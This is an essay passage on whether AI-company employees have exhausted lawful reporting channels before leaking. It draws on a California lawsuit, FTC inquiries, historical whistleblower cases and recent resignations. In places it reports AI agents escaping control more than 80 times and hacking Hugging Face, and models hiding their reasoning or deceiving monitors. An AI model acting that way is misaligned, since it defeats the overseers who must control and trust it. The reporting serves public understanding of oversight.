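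The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems, and that its testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI bodies, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every misleading statement separately. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more to an employee worried about safety.

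According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 attacks of the same kind. These are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK points out, and some may have been minor.

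Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September. The complaint accuses OpenAI of continuing "to stonewall" by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It says the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this account of its conduct. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He also said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. These statements do not explain what it withheld from the state. The company may have had legitimate reasons for withholding material, such as protecting legal advice or other organisations'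 security details, and it had less than seven weeks between the September subpoena and the suit. No court has yet decided who is right.

### Does the suit show a working channel?

The suit is good evidence that OpenAI has not captured the Attorney General's office. There were reasons to wonder whether it had. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. In May, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups, complained in *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) that Bonta had let the company restructure without adequately protecting its nonprofit mission. An official with those incentives might have preferred to do nothing, but six months later Bonta asked a court to change how the company operates.

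The suit also shows how slow the office can be. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, the subpoena followed in September, about ten weeks later, and the suit came almost 17 weeks after the disclosure. That is quick for a complicated lawsuit, but too slow for an engineer who needs an answer before 20 March. Because the incident was already public, the case does not show how quickly officials would react to a confidential letter about something that hasn't happened.

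The alleged stonewalling suggests the channel is somewhat weak, because a subpoena is of limited use if a company can delay its answer or answer only in part. But the stonewalling also makes an insider's report more useful. An employee who knows that a detailed incident log exists could tell the state which document to ask for, and the judge could then order OpenAI to produce it. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invited anyone with information about this or similar cybersecurity incidents to come forward.

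The complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Officials therefore take some notice of what staff say in public. It is unclear whether any employee's confidential report contributed to the suit.

An OpenAI employee with evidence about these incidents would now find it very hard to justify leaking it without first telling the Attorney General. We can infer much less from the suit about how his office would treat a researcher at another company who fears a lawful release. Other states may also be receptive to reports about OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states have jointly demanded answers about the hack.

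### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the same kind of incident. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported the investigation at the end of September. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on 14 October, each demand more than 50 pages long. Curi's unnamed source said the commission asked about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and planned to make senior executives testify.

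The FTC can therefore compel answers, but mainly to find out whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. If the engineer's company told customers that the released model had passed its weapons test, her evidence would fit the investigation well. Evidence of a flaw in a model that only the company's own staff use would fit less well.

The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new body that deals with AI. An employee might reasonably ask whether Ferguson could pursue a company the president wanted to protect. But Curi describes the administration as increasingly aggressive towards AI companies, and the force has announced that these companies must immediately report and fix incidents. Ferguson's two roles show that the commission is close to the White House, but they aren't enough to show that the companies have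 captured it.

One earlier case suggests that a report to the FTC can be part of an effective effort. AIWI describes an insider who publicly reported violent and sexualised images from an AI image generator to the FTC and the US Senate. Safety updates to the product and a public acknowledgement from OpenAI followed. The publicity may have mattered more than the involvement of the FTC or the Senate.

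The accord that Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia works differently. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control that the companies promised to maintain:

1. internal controls on what their models can do
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
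4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The accord also does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

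The published descriptions of the accord don't mention a right for staff to contact the auditor or the committee, so it doesn't give the engineer anyone new to report to. It might still help her. If her company appoints an auditor, she can ask in writing whether staff may speak to that person. If the company advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one, it might have deceived its customers, which the FTC could investigate. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, these are promises by companies to check themselves, and an employee who doesn't rely on them is not bypassing a public authority.

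### What AI company staff expect from the government

According to Ganz and Koch, every respondent in an AIWI survey of employees at the leading AI companies was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection.

Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, which matters a lot. If 10 randomly chosen employees all lacked confidence, up to 26% of their colleagues could still be confident, at the usual 95% level of statistical certainty. If 100 did, the limit would be about 3%. The respondents may also have been atypical, since people who distrust official channels are probably more willing to answer a whistleblowing charity's questions.

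The survey also predates the investigations of 2026. Someone who doubted in 2025 that the government would act might have changed their mind after two subpoenas and a lawsuit. The question was about "the government" as a whole, so a respondent could have had little faith in Congress but some in California's government.

AIWI has separately reported that staff suspect an internal report would be ineffective, or even a trap. One anonymous employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken training on the company's whistleblowing process. If true, this is a specific warning sign that an employee could check by asking colleagues.

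A newer survey by AIWI and Coventry University may provide better evidence. It includes questions about company details that only staff would be likely to know, to filter out impostors. But every question is optional, and respondents don't have to name their employer. This protects them, but the results may not show whether distrust is concentrated at one company, which makes it harder for an employee to use the survey as evidence about her own company's hotline.

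The surveys measure expectations, which can be wrong in either direction. AIWI also studied AI and technology whistleblowers and found that they usually reported outside after internal reporting had failed. This is evidence that some internal channels failed, but not of how often, because problems that managers quietly fix seldom become public. Widespread distrust can help explain why an employee skipped a channel, but she needs some evidence about that channel to justify skipping it.

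### How often retaliation complaints succeed

An employee who suffers retaliation may have to use a second channel to get her job back, and that one can be weak too. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examines complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report investor fraud. In the law's first three years, employees won only 3.6% of the cases decided by Labor Department investigators and 6.5% of those that went on to administrative judges. These figures exclude settlements, which also give some employees money or a job.

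Moberly found that officials often rejected complaints on narrow legal grounds, such as a missed deadline or an employer the law did not cover, and sometimes misapplied the law's rules on proof. A low success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that most complaints were bad. The federal AI whistleblower bill would send complaints to the same department first. A legal ban on retaliation thus does not guarantee that an employee will keep her job.

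Estimates of how many whistleblowers suffer retaliation vary greatly. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined major frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. But in the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 National Business Ethics Survey, only 21% of workers who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation.

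The first figure comes from people who exposed frauds large enough to become public, and the second from a survey of ordinary workers, whose reports often concerned smaller matters. An engineer who politely asks her manager about a missing test is probably closer to the second group, while one who accuses the chief executive of deceiving a regulator is closer to the first. Neither figure measures the chance that a report will fix the problem, since a company can act on a warning and still punish the person who gave it.

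### Thomas Drake at the National Security Agency

Thomas Drake began work as a senior executive at the US National Security Agency on 11 September 2001. He came to believe that the agency was spying on Americans illegally and wasting enormous sums on Trailblazer, a system for analysing intercepted communications. According to Jane Mayer's *The Secret Sharer* (The New Yorker, 2011), he took his concerns to his superiors, the agency's inspector general and congressional investigators. He also gave evidence to the Defense Department's inspector general after several former officials complained about Trailblazer in September 2002.

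The inspector general finished a report in December 2004 that supported important parts of the complaint about waste, but the report was secret. Drake later gave a Baltimore Sun reporter information that he said was unclassified. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten offences, five under the Espionage Act. They dropped all ten the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to probation and community service.

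The Defense Department's inspector general took 27 months to produce the report, and could recommend changes to the agency but not order them. Drake could have seen both problems by 2005. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later made the more serious allegation that colleagues had helped the Justice Department identify Drake as a source and had destroyed documents relevant to his defence. If Crane is right, the office exposed a person it was supposed to protect. But his allegations became widely known only in 2016, so they aren't evidence of what Drake should have known when he went to the press.

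The channel was still of some use, because an independent office with access to secret records had confirmed part of the complaint about Trailblazer. That made it less likely that the critics had misunderstood the programme, though the office did not confirm everything Drake believed about surveillance.

His case shows the risk of using several channels that share an employer. The NSA, the Defense Department's inspector general and the prosecutors all belonged to the executive branch. An AI engineer can report to a state attorney general, who does not answer to her company, so she has less reason to assume that one official's bad conduct will affect the next. That might change if she worked on a classified government project.

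### Boeing's delegated inspectors

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate some of its safety work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives checked parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. They owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing set their pay and promotions. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and investigators linked both to flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

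The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described conflicts of interest in this arrangement in its 2020 final report on the aircraft. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay he considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the result. In a 2016 company survey of authorised representatives, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

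Most respondents did not report undue pressure, so the arrangement had not corrupted everyone in it. But although these representatives acted for the FAA, an engineer who warned one of them had not necessarily told the agency, and would still have had to contact it directly. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, so even the FAA showed some signs of capture.

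After the crashes, Congress banned manufacturers from interfering with authorised representatives and made it easier for them to speak directly to the FAA. When an outside auditor examines a model, AI company staff can check for similar safeguards by asking who chose the auditor, who can end the contract, and whether the auditor can contact a public authority without the company's permission. If the company controls all three, a report to the auditor may still correct an employee's mistake, but it is no substitute for a report to the state.

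### Calling a channel captured after losing an argument

Anyone who loses an argument can say the judge was biased. Claims of capture are especially convenient because every rejection can seem like further proof. An engineer who trusts the hotline's reviewers when they agree with her but calls them corrupt when they reject her report could never learn that she was wrong.

A rejection is in fact quite weak evidence of capture. Suppose that before she reports, the engineer puts the chance that a reviewer is captured at 20%. A captured reviewer would reject 95% of reports. An honest one would reject 80% of mistaken reports and 30% of correct ones, so if she is 50% confident in her concern, she should expect an honest reviewer to reject it 55% of the time. After a rejection, the chance that the reviewer is captured is

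(0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55) ≈ 30%.

If she had been certain she was right, the same calculation would give about 44%, because she would have expected an honest reviewer to reject her only 30% of the time. So overconfidence about the danger also makes a person too quick to believe that others are corrupt.

She needs evidence of capture that would exist even if the reviewer had agreed with her. Suppose, using invented figures, that she puts the chance of capture at 30%, and that 60% of captured reviewers but only 5% of honest ones would forward a confidential report to the executive it accused. If she learns that her reviewer did this, the chance of capture rises to about 84%. An outsider could verify the forwarded email without judging whether the model is dangerous.

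Other useful evidence includes a rule that lets the executive choose the reviewer, a log showing that nobody opened the test record, and similar treatment of colleagues whose concerns later proved correct. The evidence should also concern the channel she wants to skip. The Information reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The letter may show hostility to scrutiny at one company, but it is not evidence about the hotline at an employee's own company.

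She can also write down, before she reports, what she would accept as a fair review, so that she doesn't later judge the review by its outcome. She might decide that someone outside the release team must look at the test record and give reasons within ten days. If that happens and the answer is still no, she should not call the channel captured. If the executive's deputy replies within an hour that the matter is closed, she can object to the process whether or not she is right about the model.

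One problem with demanding such evidence is that a well-run cover-up leaves little of it. But an employee who suspects capture can go to another protected channel without proving anything. She needs strong evidence only if she wants to cite capture to justify an unauthorised disclosure, and proof that her company controls its hotline is not evidence against a public authority the company does not control.

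## Lawful steps that remain when reporting has failed

An employee whose reports to the company and the authorities have all failed can still lawfully join colleagues in an appeal, refuse some of her work, talk to legislators, or criticize the company in public without revealing anything confidential. Whether she has reached the last resort depends partly on whether she must try these steps first.

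Rawls counts legal demonstrations among the normal appeals that should fail before anyone breaks the law. De George, however, treats going public as the drastic act that needs a justification, so he has no reason to require it first. But his conditions don't distinguish criticizing a company from disclosing its secrets. An AI employee can criticize a company without disclosing its secrets, and doing so is closer to one of Rawls's normal appeals.

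The strict reading of exhaustion requires an employee to try every lawful step, even resignation, before making an unauthorised disclosure. That could be self-defeating, because she can no longer see the evidence once she has resigned. The reasonable-prospect reading requires only steps that might fix the problem or expose a mistake in time. A step is unlikely to do either if she has to leave out the facts that worry her.

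| Step | Can it convey confidential evidence? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Yes, to the lawyer | Fees and some delay |
| Joint appeal | Inside the company, but not in public | Time to organise, and a reputation as a critic |
| Refusal of work | Only to the employer | Discipline or dismissal |
| Testimony to legislators | Sometimes | Delay, publicity and possible retaliation |
| Resignation and a public statement | No | Pay, unvested equity and access to the evidence |

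### Legal advice and support organisations

An employee who reported without a lawyer should see one before going further. The lawyer may know of an authority she has overlooked, or may be able to submit a report without naming her. If she wants to speak publicly, the lawyer can mark each sentence in her draft that relies on confidential information. She may have to pay the lawyer herself, since reporting a danger that breaks no law is unlikely to bring a reward or damages that the lawyer could share.

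A lawyer usually can't say whether the model is dangerous. AIWI has offered a service called Third Opinion, which puts insiders' questions to independent experts without asking for confidential information. The engineer whose company tested the wrong version of a model could ask how much a few weeks of extra training typically changes the result of a biological weapons test. If the expert says it hardly ever makes a difference, she learns that her concern is probably less serious than she thought, without revealing where she works.

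An employee should nearly always get advice before a serious breach, because asking takes little effort and can correct a mistake. The exception is when harm is so imminent that even a phone call would take too long.

### Appeals with colleagues

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali et al.). They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, allow open criticism, and create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

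The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous route existed, staff should use it first. So they proposed their own last-resort condition, which required staff to report through that route but did not require them to warn the public.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy four months later, and Senator Grassley introduced his bill the following May. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but OpenAI was also under pressure over its exit agreements.

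*Pacing the Frontier*, a much larger letter, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the first signatories. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI development. The letter eventually had 1,386 signatories, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen* (2026), which also cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that they did not want a pause now but wanted one to be possible.

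The Irish Times reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already met after the hack to decide what to do, and that many agreed companies were building AI too quickly. The letter took this concern to Washington partly because no single company could risk slowing down alone, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies also feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law.

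Fortune (2026) links growing concern among staff to decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training. But the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, so they might have paused anyway.

A letter that a chief executive signs hardly challenges the company, so it was probably safe for an employee to sign, and her signature is little evidence of whether she has tried to change her employer's mind. One more name on a list of over a thousand also adds almost nothing. If the engineer instead found four colleagues who knew about the missing test, the five could send the board a private letter that includes the test record. This would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, since each would have had a chance to find a mistake before signing.

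Organising takes time and carries some risk. American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it may not cover a petition about public safety, and it excludes most managers. In September 2026, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". The Irish Times reported that some AI workers were already joking that they had lost count of the letters they had signed. A lasting organisation could be more useful than another letter, because it could check months later whether the company had kept its promises.

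### Refusing particular work

Refusal works best when the company needs a particular person's agreement. Suppose the engineer normally approves the safety report's section on biological weapons. If she won't approve the claim that the released model passed its test, the company has to find someone else who will, and that person is likely to ask why she refused. Refusing to write ordinary code has less effect because a manager can quickly give the task to a colleague.

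Refusing to work on a model keeps an employee from taking part in something she believes is seriously wrong. But if a tester refuses all work on a dangerous model, the project may lose the person most likely to find its faults. She should usually refuse only the task that increases the danger, such as removing a safeguard, and continue testing.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, ended his public statement with a related appeal to researchers. He asked whether they were prepared to start advanced reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding success, without fully understanding the resulting systems, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Refusing to start such a run might delay it if a whole team took part, but one person could hardly delay it alone.

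Google employees set a precedent in 2018, when nine engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed the feature. The same year, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. These employees objected to working for the military, which their colleagues could judge without seeing secret evidence. Colleagues will find it harder to join a refusal over a test result that only a few people have seen.

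Refusing to approve the report is risky for the engineer unless the report would be illegal, because California law doesn't protect employees who refuse work that is lawful but dangerous. If she is likely to lose her job for refusing and the company could easily replace her, she doesn't have to try this step before claiming she has reached the last resort.

### Talking to legislators

A legislative committee can demand records and question executives under oath, though a legislator can't stop a release. Unlike a journalist, a committee can also hear sensitive evidence in a closed session. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. His testimony was considerably more specific than the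 "Right to Warn" letter he had signed three months earlier. Two years later, Congress still had not passed a whistleblower law for AI.

Testifying voluntarily doesn't cancel a confidentiality agreement, and most private employees have little legal protection when they go to Congress. But a private agreement is generally no excuse for refusing to answer a subpoena. The engineer could ask her lawyer whether she may tell committee staff which document to request, without describing its contents. She should also find out how the staff would handle the document, since members of Congress can publish what they receive.

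By late 2026 some legislators were asking to hear from AI company staff. After press reports that November about unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. An employee with evidence of a continuing danger would have had good reason to contact either of them, but less reason to do so over a release two days away, because committees rarely move that quickly.

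### Resignation and public warning

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He told The New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed.

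By refusing to sign the non-disparagement agreement, he risked equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement, so he could criticize OpenAI but not reveal its secrets. He then told Vox about the exit terms, which OpenAI had used since at least 2019. After the press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from most of the non-disparagement agreements.

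Kokotajlo's refusal succeeded partly because anyone could read the agreement and see what was wrong with it. His broader fear, about how OpenAI would behave in a future crisis, was much harder for a reporter to check.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Within two weeks OpenAI had formed the first version of its Safety and Security Committee, which answered some of the criticism, but it had also disbanded the team that Leike had wanted it to support.

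Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. He had worked on the early stages of model training for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a post on 8 September 2026, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

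Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Rawls regards accepting the penalty for breaking the law as partly a proof of sincerity, and giving up equity can serve the same purpose when the act is lawful. Giving it up doesn't show that Coxon's forecast was right, and he still owned equity in OpenAI.

Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. He did not describe any report that Anthropic had rejected, and it is hard to see what a hotline could have done with a complaint about the whole industry's direction. This does not count against him, because a public statement that reveals no secrets requires much less prior effort to use reporting channels than a leak does.

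Within days, staff at several companies were urging their executives to pause. Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused, since Altman and Amodei had both warned about AI's dangers before, and the Hugging Face hack had already alarmed many people. Such statements commit a company to less than deciding to delay a particular model would.

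David Robinson left OpenAI later that autumn after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticized the company's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards as problems appeared. He wanted AI companies to use safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

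Robinson acknowledged that he could have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had little time for anything else, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays a Business Insider report. After so many launches, he had unusually good evidence for judging his chances of success. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its monitoring of models during training.

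Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention but said the decision to speak was his own. Critics have claimed that some of these resignations are part of a coordinated campaign, which the people concerned deny. Coordination would not make the former employees' arguments wrong, but it would make several similar statements weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

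### What is lost when a concerned employee leaves

A resignation changes who makes the next decision. If four of the ten people on a safety team want another test and three of those four resign, only one of the remaining seven still wants it. The company may then hire less worried replacements, since people who share the concerns of those who left are less likely to apply.

OpenAI lost many people of this kind in 2024. Fortune lists eight people who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever, including the co-founder John Schulman. By one estimate the Superalignment team had only about 20 members, so even a few resignations were a considerable loss of expertise.

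If the engineer resigns, she will also no longer see new test results, talk to colleagues who could tell her she is wrong, or have a say in the safety report. She should normally make any protected reports before she leaves, and ask her lawyer what records she may lawfully keep. Some people who leave also want to stop fighting. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026).

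Employees can also speak publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet. A warning from a current research leader is harder to dismiss as a grievance than one from a former employee. Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also spoke publicly while still employed.

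Staying is worthwhile only if the employee can still influence something. Mishkin encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". That question is useful for someone who approves launches, but someone whose manager has removed her from the project may find she has little leverage. An employee who stays can also end up helping to build the system she fears, which is a strong reason to leave even if nobody notices. But the last-resort condition does not require her to resign just to prove that she is serious.

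### The alarm over unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to the sources, some of these models hid their reasoning or gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

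By then staff had signed the July letter and appealed directly to executives. The report doesn't establish whether its sources had also used a hotline, written to a director or contacted the Attorney General. Some sources may have breached confidentiality by describing how secret models behaved in tests.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Infobae noted that neither company had announced it would stop releasing models.

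Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't judge the scale of the danger because the properties of unreleased models are secret. The Axios report says that many insiders are afraid, but not which model failed which test. Sources who broke a confidence to say this much may have taken on some of the moral burden of a disclosure without giving the public anything it could verify.

### Must public speech come before a breach?

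One reason to speak publicly before considering a leak is that it might work. After Coxon's statement, executives who had been racing one another voiced public support for a slower pace, and as far as anyone has shown, he revealed no trade secrets. Speaking first also gives the company a chance to show publicly that the speaker is mistaken before any confidential material is out. And an employee who has never spoken publicly can't easily claim that only a leak would attract attention.

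On the other side, a general warning may omit the one fact that matters. Suppose outsiders think there is a 5% chance that a company skipped a weapons test it had promised. A safety engineer might resign with a general warning in 6% of the cases where the company skipped the test, and in 2% of the cases where it didn't, because people also resign over other worries. After such a warning, outsiders should put the chance of a skipped test at

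(0.05 × 0.06)/(0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 14%.

If they instead saw a test record that would exist in half of the first group of cases and 1% of the second, the chance would rise to about 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator might ignore the warning and act on the record.

A company can also answer a general warning with a general reply. If a former employee calls it reckless, it can say that it slows down when necessary, and neither statement shows whether anyone tested the version released on 20 March. Each new warning may have less effect, too. Robinson admitted in his essay that announcing his resignation had become "something of a cliché".

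Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different concerns. Coxon and Robinson objected to the pace of development and to a company's culture, and they could explain their objections without secret documents. Someone with such a concern should speak out lawfully first, and would find it hard to justify a leak afterwards because the public would already know the main argument.

An employee who knows of a specific danger should ask how much she can say without the confidential evidence, which is often more than she thinks. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She could discuss the plan in detail in The New York Times because it was already public. The engineer's company has published a report claiming that its model passed a weapons test. Her lawyer may conclude that she can publicly ask which version the company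 tested, since the question is about a public claim. If the company answers, it will either correct the claim or make a second statement that the state can compare with the record.

In other cases, speaking publicly would achieve almost nothing. The researcher who found a flaw in his company's test environment can't describe it publicly without helping an attacker, and saying only that "security is inadequate" wouldn't give anyone enough information to fix it. He doesn't have to publish a vague warning and wait for it to fail. An employee also doesn't have to try a public warning first if it would prompt the company to destroy the evidence, or if the deadline is tomorrow.

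This exception gives less freedom to leak than it may appear to. An employee can skip public speech if it would convey too little without the confidential evidence she has to leave out. But a regulator or a congressional committee can examine that evidence, which is a reason to go to one of them before a newspaper, and she would need a different reason to skip them.

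## Judging whether channels were exhausted in two cases

On about 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had argued for more caution inside the company and in public. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. The seven questions for judging an employee's record are hard to apply here, because much of the record is secret and the three may not have broken confidentiality at all. It is easier to see which answers matter in an invented case with no missing facts.

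### How OpenAI came to dismiss the researchers

Korbak and Balesni studied ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to the letter that Korbak and colleagues sent to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak was also METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which Balesni also worked on. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe. She coined the term "pacing", which the *Pacing the Frontier* letter popularized in July. That letter had 394 signatories from OpenAI.

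The fullest account of the weeks before the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent it, with company secrets removed, to an outside safety researcher OpenAI had authorised him to talk to. METR had hired the same researcher to help read the logs of the hack, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

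On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had sent the outside researcher disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. The three and the outside researcher all deny leaking confidential information to The Information.

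They published their letter on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI also told NPR that each of them had violated its policies more than once, KJZZ reported.

| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
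|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated breaches of clear policies on sensitive information | A pretext for punishing safety work and contact with outsiders |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it outside established procedures | They never shared it with anyone outside the company |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice, according to Korbak |
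| An executive's email account | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly opening the account; she says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

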